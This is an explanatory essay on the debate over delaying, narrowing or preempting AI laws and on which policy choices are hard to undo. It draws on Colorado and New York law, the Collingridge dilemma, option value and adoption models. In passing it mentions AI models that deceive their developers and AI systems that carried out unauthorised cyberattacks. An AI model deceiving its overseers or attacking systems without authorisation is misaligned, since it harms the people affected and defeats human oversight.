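# Arguments for slowing or loosening AI governance, and the question of which decisions can be undone

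## What it means to loosen AI governance, and who wants it

AI governance is the set of laws, official standards and company commitments that direct how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Loosening it means making any decision that leaves AI developers or users with fewer obligations, or later ones, than they would otherwise have. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed AI-specific laws, and throughout that time some people have argued that governments should delay, narrow or repeal such laws. One of their reasons is that mistakes in early laws may be hard to undo. Their critics reply that a decision to leave a technology without rules can be just as hard to reverse, and that some harms are permanent.

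### Slowing rules and slowing AI

People who want to "slow down" on AI may want legislatures to write rules more slowly, or they may want companies to build AI systems more slowly. US President Donald Trump favours slower rulemaking but opposes slower development. In December 2025 he signed an executive order meant to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the state laws it considers too burdensome, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports. Trump has also bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

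Phil Aroneanu, who directs a campaign group called Irreplaceable, has the opposite pair of views. He wants companies to halt frontier development (work on the most capable general-purpose models), partly because a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

### Five kinds of loosening

- Declining to enact means leaving a proposed rule unmade. California's governor did this in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain, would have made frontier developers submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass-casualty harms.
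- Delaying means moving the date on which a rule starts to apply. Colorado put back the start of its 2024 AI Act from 1 February 2026 to June 2026, as Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* recounts.
- Narrowing means keeping a rule but applying it to fewer people, systems or activities. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its Act with one that, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), covers only automated systems that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit.
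- Repealing means ending a rule that already exists. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had placed certain obligations on developers of very large models.
- Preempting means taking away a lower government's power to make or enforce a rule, which in the United States usually means that federal law displaces state law. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models.

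The kinds overlap in practice. Colorado's legislature formally repealed parts of the 2024 Act, re-enacted them in narrower form, and delayed the start date again, to 1 January 2027. It also tightened some rules. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* points out that the new law covers more financial and healthcare organisations and stops developers and their customers from shifting responsibility for discrimination by contract. The pressure for change did not come only from opponents of regulation. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both versions, described the first as "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

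### The rules that exist in December 2026

Three American states have passed broad safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but only California's is in effect so far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour reporting deadline, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but its most demanding requirements, a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*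 (2026) and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They address the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

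The EU's AI Act goes further because it regulates many uses of AI as well as the models. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. A July 2026 amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy as largely voluntary and led by industry. Its main recent product is an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. Several bills before Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but in early December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final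 law. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress may take a different course, although Trump keeps his veto.

### Preemption and moratoria

The American rules on frontier AI are state rules, so one act of Congress could displace all of them. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. The authority to preempt state law lies with Congress, not the president, as Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Trump's order of December 2025 therefore pressures states instead. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and tells the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the department considers onerous.

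A preemptive federal law can set a ceiling, which state requirements may not exceed, or a floor, which every state must accept but may add to. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been working on a floor. Her revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most capable models, would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

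A moratorium is a fixed period in which a government may not make or enforce certain rules. (Campaigners also use the word for a pause in AI development, which is a different proposal.) A moratorium need not replace the rules it suspends. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recalls that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a bill. That ban would not have replaced the state rules it blocked.

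The House draft of June 2026, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is a more mixed case. It would freeze state laws on how developers build models, but it would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the freeze and the audit duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would tighten the rules for large developers in one respect, because neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

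The draft's effect also depends on where building a model ends and using it begins. States would keep their rules on use, along with their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the freeze would apply to a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Other statutes are harder to classify. One Texas law, for example, covers both building and use, since it forbids developing AI that encourages suicide and requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI to consumers.

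### Who wants what

The most minimal position is that AI needs no law of its own. On this view, a new statute would add paperwork but forbid little, because fraud, negligence and discrimination are already unlawful whatever tool a person uses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, comes near this position without adopting it. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, he accepts "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" and expects the prospect of a presidential veto to keep out heavier bills. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. But they argue that frontier systems may bring new types of risk, such as models that deceive their developers, and that the chief task of regulation for now is to let governments and the public find out how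 large those risks are. Existing law does this badly because most of it applies after someone has been harmed.

David Sacks, as the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued for one light federal standard in place of state laws. He said a "patchwork" of differing state laws would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead over its rivals. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with a political fund that launched with $100 million from technology investors, made the same case in Semafor and put the number of state AI proposals and laws at about 1,200. That figure is a poor measure of what firms must do today, because it counts bills together with laws, and the three frontier laws share most of their definitions and core duties. But those three laws differ on audits and reporting deadlines, so a developer still has some duplicate work.

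Obernolte wants binding rules for frontier developers and lighter treatment for everyone else. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he presents the FRONTIER Act as oversight of the largest developers and most advanced models. His wider package would also preempt state laws, so he belongs partly with Sacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), OpenAI supported it because rules for the most capable models, in its view, guard against the worst harms while smaller companies keep innovating.

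Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of AI start-ups, objected that audits would be an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. Most of this objection does not apply, because the bill requires audits only for developers with revenue above $500 million. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had a better objection. Its representative said in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without any established national standard. On the other side, Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania called such requirements modest and said they should be a foundation for accountability, not its upper limit.

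People in this camp also disagree about how to decide who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a threshold based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, goes out of date quickly. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. They would base coverage on the company instead, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research. The state laws partly do this by adding a revenue test to the compute test.

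Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. She told Semafor that a federal moratorium on state rules would be a mistake, and cited Tennessee, which protects its singers against imitation of their voices and likenesses. She said AI may one day detect such fakes, but until then Congress should respect what the states have chosen to protect.

Others want to stop frontier development itself, and their campaign has grown after a year in which AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Aroneanu's group wants to halt all frontier development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Unlike Sanders's ban, a pause can end when Congress has written its laws.

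### Where reversibility enters

The case for a halt clearly depends on the claim that some mistakes can't be undone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that AI companies themselves warn of a good chance that human life will end if they succeed in building superintelligence. If they are right, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake, so even a pause with serious drawbacks could be justified. The argument is much weaker if the dangers are ordinary and repairable.

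Complying with fifty sets of rules would cost money even if every state could repeal its own tomorrow, so the case for a single federal standard doesn't depend on state rules being hard to undo. The case for passing that standard soon assumes that waiting will make state laws harder to override. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a policy group, told a panel in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", since the states keep adding laws that differ from one another. He was predicting how hard it will be politically for Congress to override state laws, not how hard it will be for states to change their own.

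Someone who thinks existing law suffices also doesn't need to assume that harms can be reversed, provided that existing law covers them. Many people who lean this way hold the weaker view that legislators should act once a gap appears, which means they assume that any harm done before then can be put right.

Supporters of frontier-only rules mainly argue that regulation should be proportionate, with the heaviest duties falling on the few firms whose systems could do the most damage. Reversibility also matters, both because the harms they single out include mass deaths, which no later law can repair, and because an outdated compute threshold is a lasting problem only if legislatures find it hard to amend.

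Lummis treats a state law like Tennessee's as a stopgap, useful until the technology solves the problem. She assumes, without saying so, that the state will drop or revise the law once it is no longer needed. Many advocates of loosening doubt that legislatures do this.

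## What makes a decision irreversible

People who call a decision irreversible may mean that it can't be undone, that it never will be, or that undoing it wouldn't restore the earlier situation, and they often don't say which. Tennessee's legislature, for example, could repeal its law on imitated voices in a single session, but it may never do so, and a repeal might not leave everyone as they were before the law passed. The same vagueness appears in environmental research, where a review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility*, found that 74.7% of the articles that made substantive use of the terms never defined them.

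A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost so much or take so long that it would no longer help. This definition falls between two extremes that are too broad or too narrow to be useful. Taken literally, "irreversible" covers everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, note that the word can also cover nothing, since people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and money.

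### Four questions to ask

- **Law:** may anyone lawfully undo the decision?
- **Cost:** what would undoing it cost, and who would pay?
- **Time:** how long would it take?
- **Restoration:** would undoing it bring back what people lost?

The questions about cost, time and restoration resemble the three variables Verbruggen (2013) uses to measure reversibility in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*: the cost of revoking an action, how long its effects last, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroyed. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with absolute irreversibility at one end. The legal question needs separate treatment because governments can often revoke a decision with one vote or signature, which makes the decision look more reversible than it is.

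People most easily forget to ask whether what was lost can be restored. Pols and Romijn give the example of someone who breaks another person's escargot tongs and buys a new pair. The new tongs do the same job, so the owner has lost nothing that matters. But if a community loses a sacred grove, a newly planted one would not replace it, because the community valued that particular grove. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, similarly calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what people can do is not enough.

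Whether a decision can be undone also depends on whom it affects. Pols and Romijn argue that soil erosion is irreversible for a farming community if the community cannot repair the damage itself, within a human lifetime and with the resources it has, even if the soil might recover over geological time. Similarly, a large AI company may treat two years under a bad rule as an expense, but repealing the rule does not help a start-up that closed in the first year.

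An irreversible change is not necessarily bad. Pols and Romijn mention education, which permanently changes people and usually benefits them. So anyone who objects to a decision because it is permanent still has to show that it does harm.

### Four things that may be irreversible

In arguments about AI governance, "irreversible" may describe a rule, the absence of a rule, the spread of a technology, or a harm. Suppose a legislature decides not to regulate the publication of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. A developer then publishes the weights of a powerful model, and thousands of people download them. One of them uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The legislature can pass a rule the following month, but it has no practical way to collect the copies and cannot bring back the patient. The argument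 that "we can always regulate later" therefore applies to the legislature's inaction but not to the death.

Opponents of regulation can give a similar example, in which a badly drafted statute leads a company to abandon a diagnostic tool, and a patient whose illness the tool would have caught dies. Amending the statute would not undo the death, so in this case supporters of regulation would be wrong to take comfort from the fact that laws can change.

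Much of the dispute comes from switching between these objects without saying so. For example, the fact that legislatures seldom repeal laws does not show that a mistaken law does permanent damage. A law can last for thirty years and do little harm, while another can ruin a company in the two years before its repeal. Similarly, a technology can spread beyond recall without causing anyone permanent harm.

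The absence of a rule is the hardest of these to examine because it has no text to repeal and no adoption date. It can still become difficult to end, because companies may build their businesses on the assumption that no rule will come. Websites similarly built theirs on Section 230, the 1996 American law that shields them from most liability for what their users post.

### The Collingridge dilemma

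David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments struggle to control a technology at any stage of its life. While the technology is new, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so (the information problem). Once the effects are plain, people and companies have organised their lives around the technology (the power problem). Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book as saying that by then "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause.

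The power problem concerns cost and time much more than legal authority. A government that lets a technology spread usually keeps the right to restrict it later, but doing so may become unaffordable.

People who want to loosen AI governance tend to argue that governments don't yet know enough about the problems AI causes. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, attributes to Silicon Valley libertarians in particular the view that governments should wait until they understand those problems. The article includes a good example in favour of waiting. In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

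Supporters of early rules rely on the power problem. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach would rather control how developers introduce a technology than regulate it once it is already "deeply entrenched". Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, quotes Wallach in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) and complains that scholars who cite Collingridge in this way call for early control but rarely say what the controls should be. His complaint is fair, and it reflects the information problem, since people cannot write a detailed plan for preventing effects they cannot foresee.

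Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also oppose waiting. They write that "not acting is not just a pause but a decision", and compare it to allowing pollution first and cleaning it up later. The comparison weakens the case for waiting less than they intend, because rich countries did clean up a great deal of pollution late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of such cases and finds that regulation usually lagged behind the technology and then caught up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began making cars cleaner. The article cites estimates that coal-fired power stations caused 23,600 deaths in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls tightened. These figures support both sides, because the government did regain control of the pollution, but later rules could not reverse the deaths it had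 already caused.

In most of the successes, according to the article, late control worked because the new technologies did harm in familiar ways, through pollutants or energy use that scientists already knew how to measure. Nuclear power and civil aviation lacked that advantage, but a small number of technically competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. The article counts technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage. General-purpose AI fits that description, although the training of the most capable models is still concentrated in a few companies, as nuclear power was. The article adds that late control succeeds in any of these cases only if nothing collapses suddenly or permanently in the meantime.

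Collingridge did not think the dilemma settled whether to act early or late. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised people to choose options whose failure they could tolerate. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and recommended options with low fixed costs where the control cost was unknown. He also preferred systems made of many small units to a few large ones, even if they were somewhat less efficient. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but his standard applies just as well to laws. It counts against both statutes that legislators will struggle to amend and products that nobody will be able to withdraw.

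### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists have studied how choices become expensive to reverse. They use the term path dependence for the way early choices shape which later ones are available or affordable. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. The engineer George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on his first railways because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured wider gauges, yet more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's. Although none of his equipment is still running, the gauge has survived because new wheels must fit existing track, new track must fit existing wheels, and every railway benefits from matching its neighbours.

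The railways are in a state of lock-in, which means that a state of affairs persists because leaving it has become costly, whether or not it is still the best one. The economist Brian Arthur showed with a simple model how this can come about. Two techniques, A and B, compete for users who arrive one after another. Some users prefer A and others prefer B. Each user's favourite is worth 10 points to them at the start and the alternative is worth 8, and every earlier adoption of a technique adds 0.1 points to its value. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a newcomer who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

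8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, that is, when *a* − *b* > 20.

Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, which may happen purely by chance, everyone who arrives chooses it, and B never recovers.

Neither technique in this version is better for everyone, so no one can say that the users chose wrongly. In Arthur's other version, users can make a real mistake. B starts at only 4 points and A at 10, but B improves three times as fast. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 points and A only 19. If each newcomer looks only at the present values, they all choose A and never find out that B would have become better.

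Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often make this mistake. As Puffert recounts their argument, a supplier who could see B's potential would sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that people seldom have such foresight about new and untested products. That seems right for AI, where developers are often unsure what their next model will be able to do.

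Liebowitz and Margolis also show that a path-dependent choice is not necessarily a bad one. It may be costly to leave and still be the best one available. It may turn out worse than an alternative that nobody could have known about at the time. Or people may know of a better alternative that is worth the cost of switching, and fail to switch because they cannot coordinate. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only this last case inefficient, because a better course was both known and feasible.

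Their optimism about markets does not apply as easily to legislatures, because nobody can make a profit by replacing a bad law with a good one. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that self-reinforcing processes are likely to be common in politics, and that some courses of action become "almost impossible to reverse". Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) summarises his reasons. Political change requires many people to act together and must pass through a dense set of institutions. Those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage. Politics is also complex and opaque, so it is hard to tell which policy caused which result.

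A law can last for centuries without being locked in, as laws against fraud have, because people still want it. A law is locked in if the legislature would change it if doing so were easy. If the legislature would still keep it, the law's age is no sign of a problem. Nobody can test this directly, but relevant evidence includes whether legislators have tried to amend the law, who stopped them, and whether the opponents defended the law on its merits. The same test applies to powers that a government adopts in a crisis and keeps afterwards, a tendency known as the ratchet effect. It also applies to the absence of a rule, since a field may have gone without a statute for decades because it never needed one.

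### Six hard cases

The table applies the four questions to six kinds of cases that come up in debates about AI. The testing body case is hypothetical.

| Case | What someone would be undoing | Law: may anyone undo it? | Cost | Time | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | The spread of a technology | Partly: a government may ban further copying and use | Beyond any realistic budget, because nobody knows who has copies | Never complete, though the model matters less as it ages | No, if someone has already misused a copy |
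| A chatbot that millions rely on | The spread of a technology | Yes | Low for the company in technical terms, high for users | Minutes to switch off, perhaps months for users to adjust | Partly: people can relearn skills, but older services may have closed |
| A statute that no majority will repeal | A rule | Yes, by an ordinary vote | Little money, great political effort | Weeks on paper, indefinite in practice | Future freedom returns, abandoned projects may not |
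| An executive order | A rule | Yes, by the president's signature | Low, unless others have already acted on it | A day for the order, longer for its effects | Mostly |
| A dissolved testing body whose staff have left | The absence of a rule, or of anyone able to apply it | Yes | High: new staff, equipment and access to companies | Probably years | Partly: nobody can recover tests that never took place |
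| A medical advance that arrives five years late | A harm | A legislature may repeal the rule that caused the delay, but not the delay | No payment buys the years back | Never | Not for patients who died waiting |

Publishing a model's weights comes closest to being irreversible in every sense. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over other people's copies. It can delete the official file, and courts can order websites to remove theirs, but private copies and copies in other countries will remain. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the developer's safeguards.

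A legal ban would still have some effect, because most businesses would obey it. But it would have the least effect on people who want the model for something already illegal, and they are the most important users to stop. Time helps somewhat more, because newer models will overtake the old one and defenders may fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Even so, a model that can help someone carry out a dangerous task does not lose that ability when a better model appears.

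The permanence of open weights is also part of their appeal. A researcher or small company with a copy can keep using it even if the developer shuts down, raises its prices or changes its terms. The objection to publishing is therefore strongest for models that could do grave harm, and weak for the many that could not. A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. But waiting also means permanently losing whatever people would have done with the model in the meantime.

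By contrast, the company can switch off the chatbot almost at once, and a government could order it to, but people who use it to work, study or talk through their troubles would be worse off. Many would move to a rival service. So although one chatbot would be fairly easy to withdraw, it would be very hard to end people's reliance on chatbots, which is the change that worries those who cite the power problem.

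Whether the statute is locked in depends on why no majority will repeal it. It merely persists if most legislators think it is a good law, but it is locked in if most would prefer a different law and a well-organised minority can block any change. Lock-in is not inevitable, since Colorado rewrote its AI Act before the Act had taken effect. That may have been easier because few companies had yet paid to comply, so few had a reason to defend the old text.

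An executive order is the most reversible of the six. Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI without a vote in Congress. But other people may make decisions because of an order, and revoking the order doesn't undo those decisions. Suppose a state repealed its AI law to keep the broadband money that Trump's December 2025 order puts at risk. If a later president revoked the order, the state's legislature would still have to pass the law again.

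A government that dissolved a body for testing AI models could re-establish it on paper within weeks. But the staff would by then have taken other jobs, and their successors would lack much of their knowledge about how to run the tests and whom to call at each company. The new staff could examine old models if the developers had kept them, but it would be too late to give a warning before those models went on sale. A cut that saves money for one year may take several years to repair, even if everyone later agrees it was a mistake.

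The late medical advance is the best example for those who say that caution also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein makes a similar point about a project to drill for oil in Alaska. Starting the project five years late would cause an irreversible loss, because the oil would not be available when it otherwise would have been. The oil's owners can still sell it later, but a patient who dies waiting for a medicine can never take it. The delay does not harm people who fall ill after the medicine arrives, though. Whether AI rules delay medicines, and by how long, is a factual question, separate from the definition of irreversibility. But if a rule does cause such a delay, its supporters cannot call the result reversible just because the legislature could repeal the rule.

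## When it pays to wait before regulating

A legislature that is unsure whether an AI system is dangerous may know more in a year, so many opponents of early rules advise waiting. Economists have used option value, the value of keeping a choice open, to work out when that advice is sound.

Suppose a town could build a car park on a meadow, and a survey due next year will show whether rare orchids grow there. If the town builds now, the survey will come too late to matter. If it waits, it can still build next year and will have lost only a year's parking fees. So building now makes sense only if the car park would earn enough to cover its costs and make up for losing the option to keep the meadow. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently that year. An irreversible step needs a larger expected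 benefit to justify it than a reversible one does, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarizes the resulting rule that a firm should generally expect more than a bare profit before it spends money it can't get back. Tewari, a venture investor who writes about companies adopting AI, also relays a warning from management scholars that a firm that puts off a decision holds a real option only if it has a credible right to act later, can limit its losses in the meantime, and will face a genuine choice when the time comes. The same test applies to legislators who say they can always regulate later.

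Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, uses option value to argue against passing AI bills. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), he accepts that technology is advancing faster than the law, but thinks governments risk getting the rules wrong if they rewrite them for every innovation. In new markets, he thinks, it is often best to wait and see where problems arise.

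He treats passing a bill as the step that is hard to undo. Someone who thinks the spread of AI is harder to undo can use the same theory to conclude that the government should restrict the technology until it knows more. A small calculation shows what each of them has to assume.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A technology is dangerous with probability *p*. If it is dangerous, it does harm *H* = 100 in each of two periods unless a rule is in place. A rule prevents all of the harm but costs *C* = 20 per period, whether or not the technology is dangerous. Everyone learns whether it is dangerous only after the first period. The legislature wants to minimize the expected sum of the harm and the cost of the rule over both periods.

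If the legislature can freely undo either choice, its first decision affects only the first period. In that period, a rule causes a loss of 20 and having no rule causes an average loss of 100*p*, so the rule is better when *p* is above 0.20.

Now suppose that the legislature can't repeal a rule once it passes. Passing a rule now costs 20 in each period, or 40 in total. Waiting has an expected cost of 100*p* in the first period, plus 20*p* in the second for a rule that is passed only if the technology turns out to be dangerous, or 120*p* in total. Passing the rule now is better only when *p* is above 40/120, or about 0.33.

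Suppose instead that a legislature that does nothing now can never act later, perhaps because the industry has grown too powerful. Passing a rule now costs 20, plus another 20 if the technology proves dangerous and the legislature keeps the rule instead of repealing it. The expected cost is therefore 20 + 20*p*, compared with 200*p* for doing nothing, so passing the rule is better when *p* is above 20/180, or about 0.11.

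If both choices are permanent, the legislature compares 40 with 200*p*, and the threshold returns to 0.20.

| What is hard to undo | Expected cost of a rule now | Expected cost of no rule now | A rule now is better if *p* is above | Costs at *p* = 0.25 (rule, no rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice | *C* + *pC* | *pH* + *pC* | *C*/*H* = 0.20 | 25, 30 |
| Only the rule | 2*C* | *pH* + *pC* | 2*C*/(*H* + *C*) = 0.33 | 40, 30 |
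| Only the absence of a rule | *C* + *pC* | 2*pH* | *C*/(2*H* − *C*) = 0.11 | 25, 50 |
| Both choices | 2*C* | 2*pH* | *C*/*H* = 0.20 | 40, 50 |

Whether irreversibility favours waiting or acting therefore depends on which choice is harder to undo. At a 25% chance of danger, the legislature should wait if only the rule is permanent, and should act if only inaction is permanent, if both are, or if neither is. Proof that legislatures rarely repeal laws doesn't justify waiting on its own, because the threshold for acting doesn't rise if inaction is equally permanent.

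In practice, each choice is only likely to be hard to undo. Let *r* be the chance that the legislature will be unable to repeal the rule, and *a* the chance that it will be unable to pass one later. The threshold is then

*p* = *C*(1 + *r*) / (*H* + *rC* + *a*(*H* − *C*)).

When *r* and *a* are equal, the threshold is *C*/*H*, whatever their value. If *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.26, and if the two values are swapped, it is 0.15.

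How long a mistake would last matters more. Suppose there are ten periods instead of two, and everybody still learns the truth after the first. A rule that nobody can repeal is then worth passing only if *p* is above 0.71. If the rule can be repealed but can't be introduced later, the threshold falls to 0.02. So two people who agree about the danger and the cost of a rule can still disagree about whether to pass it, if one expects bad laws to last for decades and the other expects industries to stay unregulated that long.

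The threshold in the example depends on whether changing the law later would still work, as well as on whether the legislature can change it. If the legislature can still pass a rule in the second period but the technology has spread too widely to be recalled, the rule will prevent nothing and the 0.11 threshold applies. If repealing a rule wouldn't bring back the products that companies abandoned because of it, the losses continue and the threshold is 0.33.

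### Learning without using the technology

In the example, the truth emerges in the second period whatever the legislature does. In reality someone has to discover it, and economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether that requires widespread use of the technology. If it doesn't, a government could restrict AI and still learn whether the restriction was necessary.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, the disaster strikes at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely. In the paper's illustration, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes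 20 years on average to arrive. On those figures, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck,

where *μ* is the current chance that the flaw exists, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it does, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss from being stuck includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero, the right-hand side would vanish, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The whole case for delay in this model comes from irreversibility.

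Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a new technology should be adopted gradually, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In their illustration, it takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. They argue that faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay takes away only a small part of its future benefits when those are very large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

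The 40- and 60-year figures depend on several assumptions, including that a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, so they are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are. The comparison between society and private firms depends less on the exact numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. A social media company, for instance, may profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy.

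The paper favors a tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector. The tax would be highest where firms would find it hardest to switch back to older technology and would bear the smallest share of the damage. A government that couldn't set so many different taxes could instead bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date. Under either policy, the government acts early to slow the technology's adoption. The model offers little support for delaying the rules themselves, because it assumes that the government can adjust them freely and that only adoption of the technology is hard to undo.

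### Learning by using it

The economist Joshua Gans objects that Acemoglu and Lensman get their result by assuming what he calls "lab learning". He makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted AI, so it is zero if nobody uses it.

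When people can stop using AI after bad news, his model favours full adoption at once as long as the chance of danger is below

(1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*),

where *b* is the benefit of full adoption in one period, *d* is the harm if AI turns out to be dangerous, and *δ* is the weight given to the second period. With the numbers from the worked example (*b* = 20, *d* = 100 and equal weight on both periods), this comes to 0.33. That is also the threshold for a rule that nobody can repeal, and the reason is similar. A ban would prevent people from finding out that the technology was safe, so the legislature would never have grounds to lift it, even though it had every right to.

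Early use is much riskier when people can't stop. With the same numbers, full adoption is then best in Gans's model only if the chance of danger is below 11%. Somewhat above that level, partial adoption is best in the first period. At a 20% chance, for example, half of the possible users should start now and the rest wait for news.

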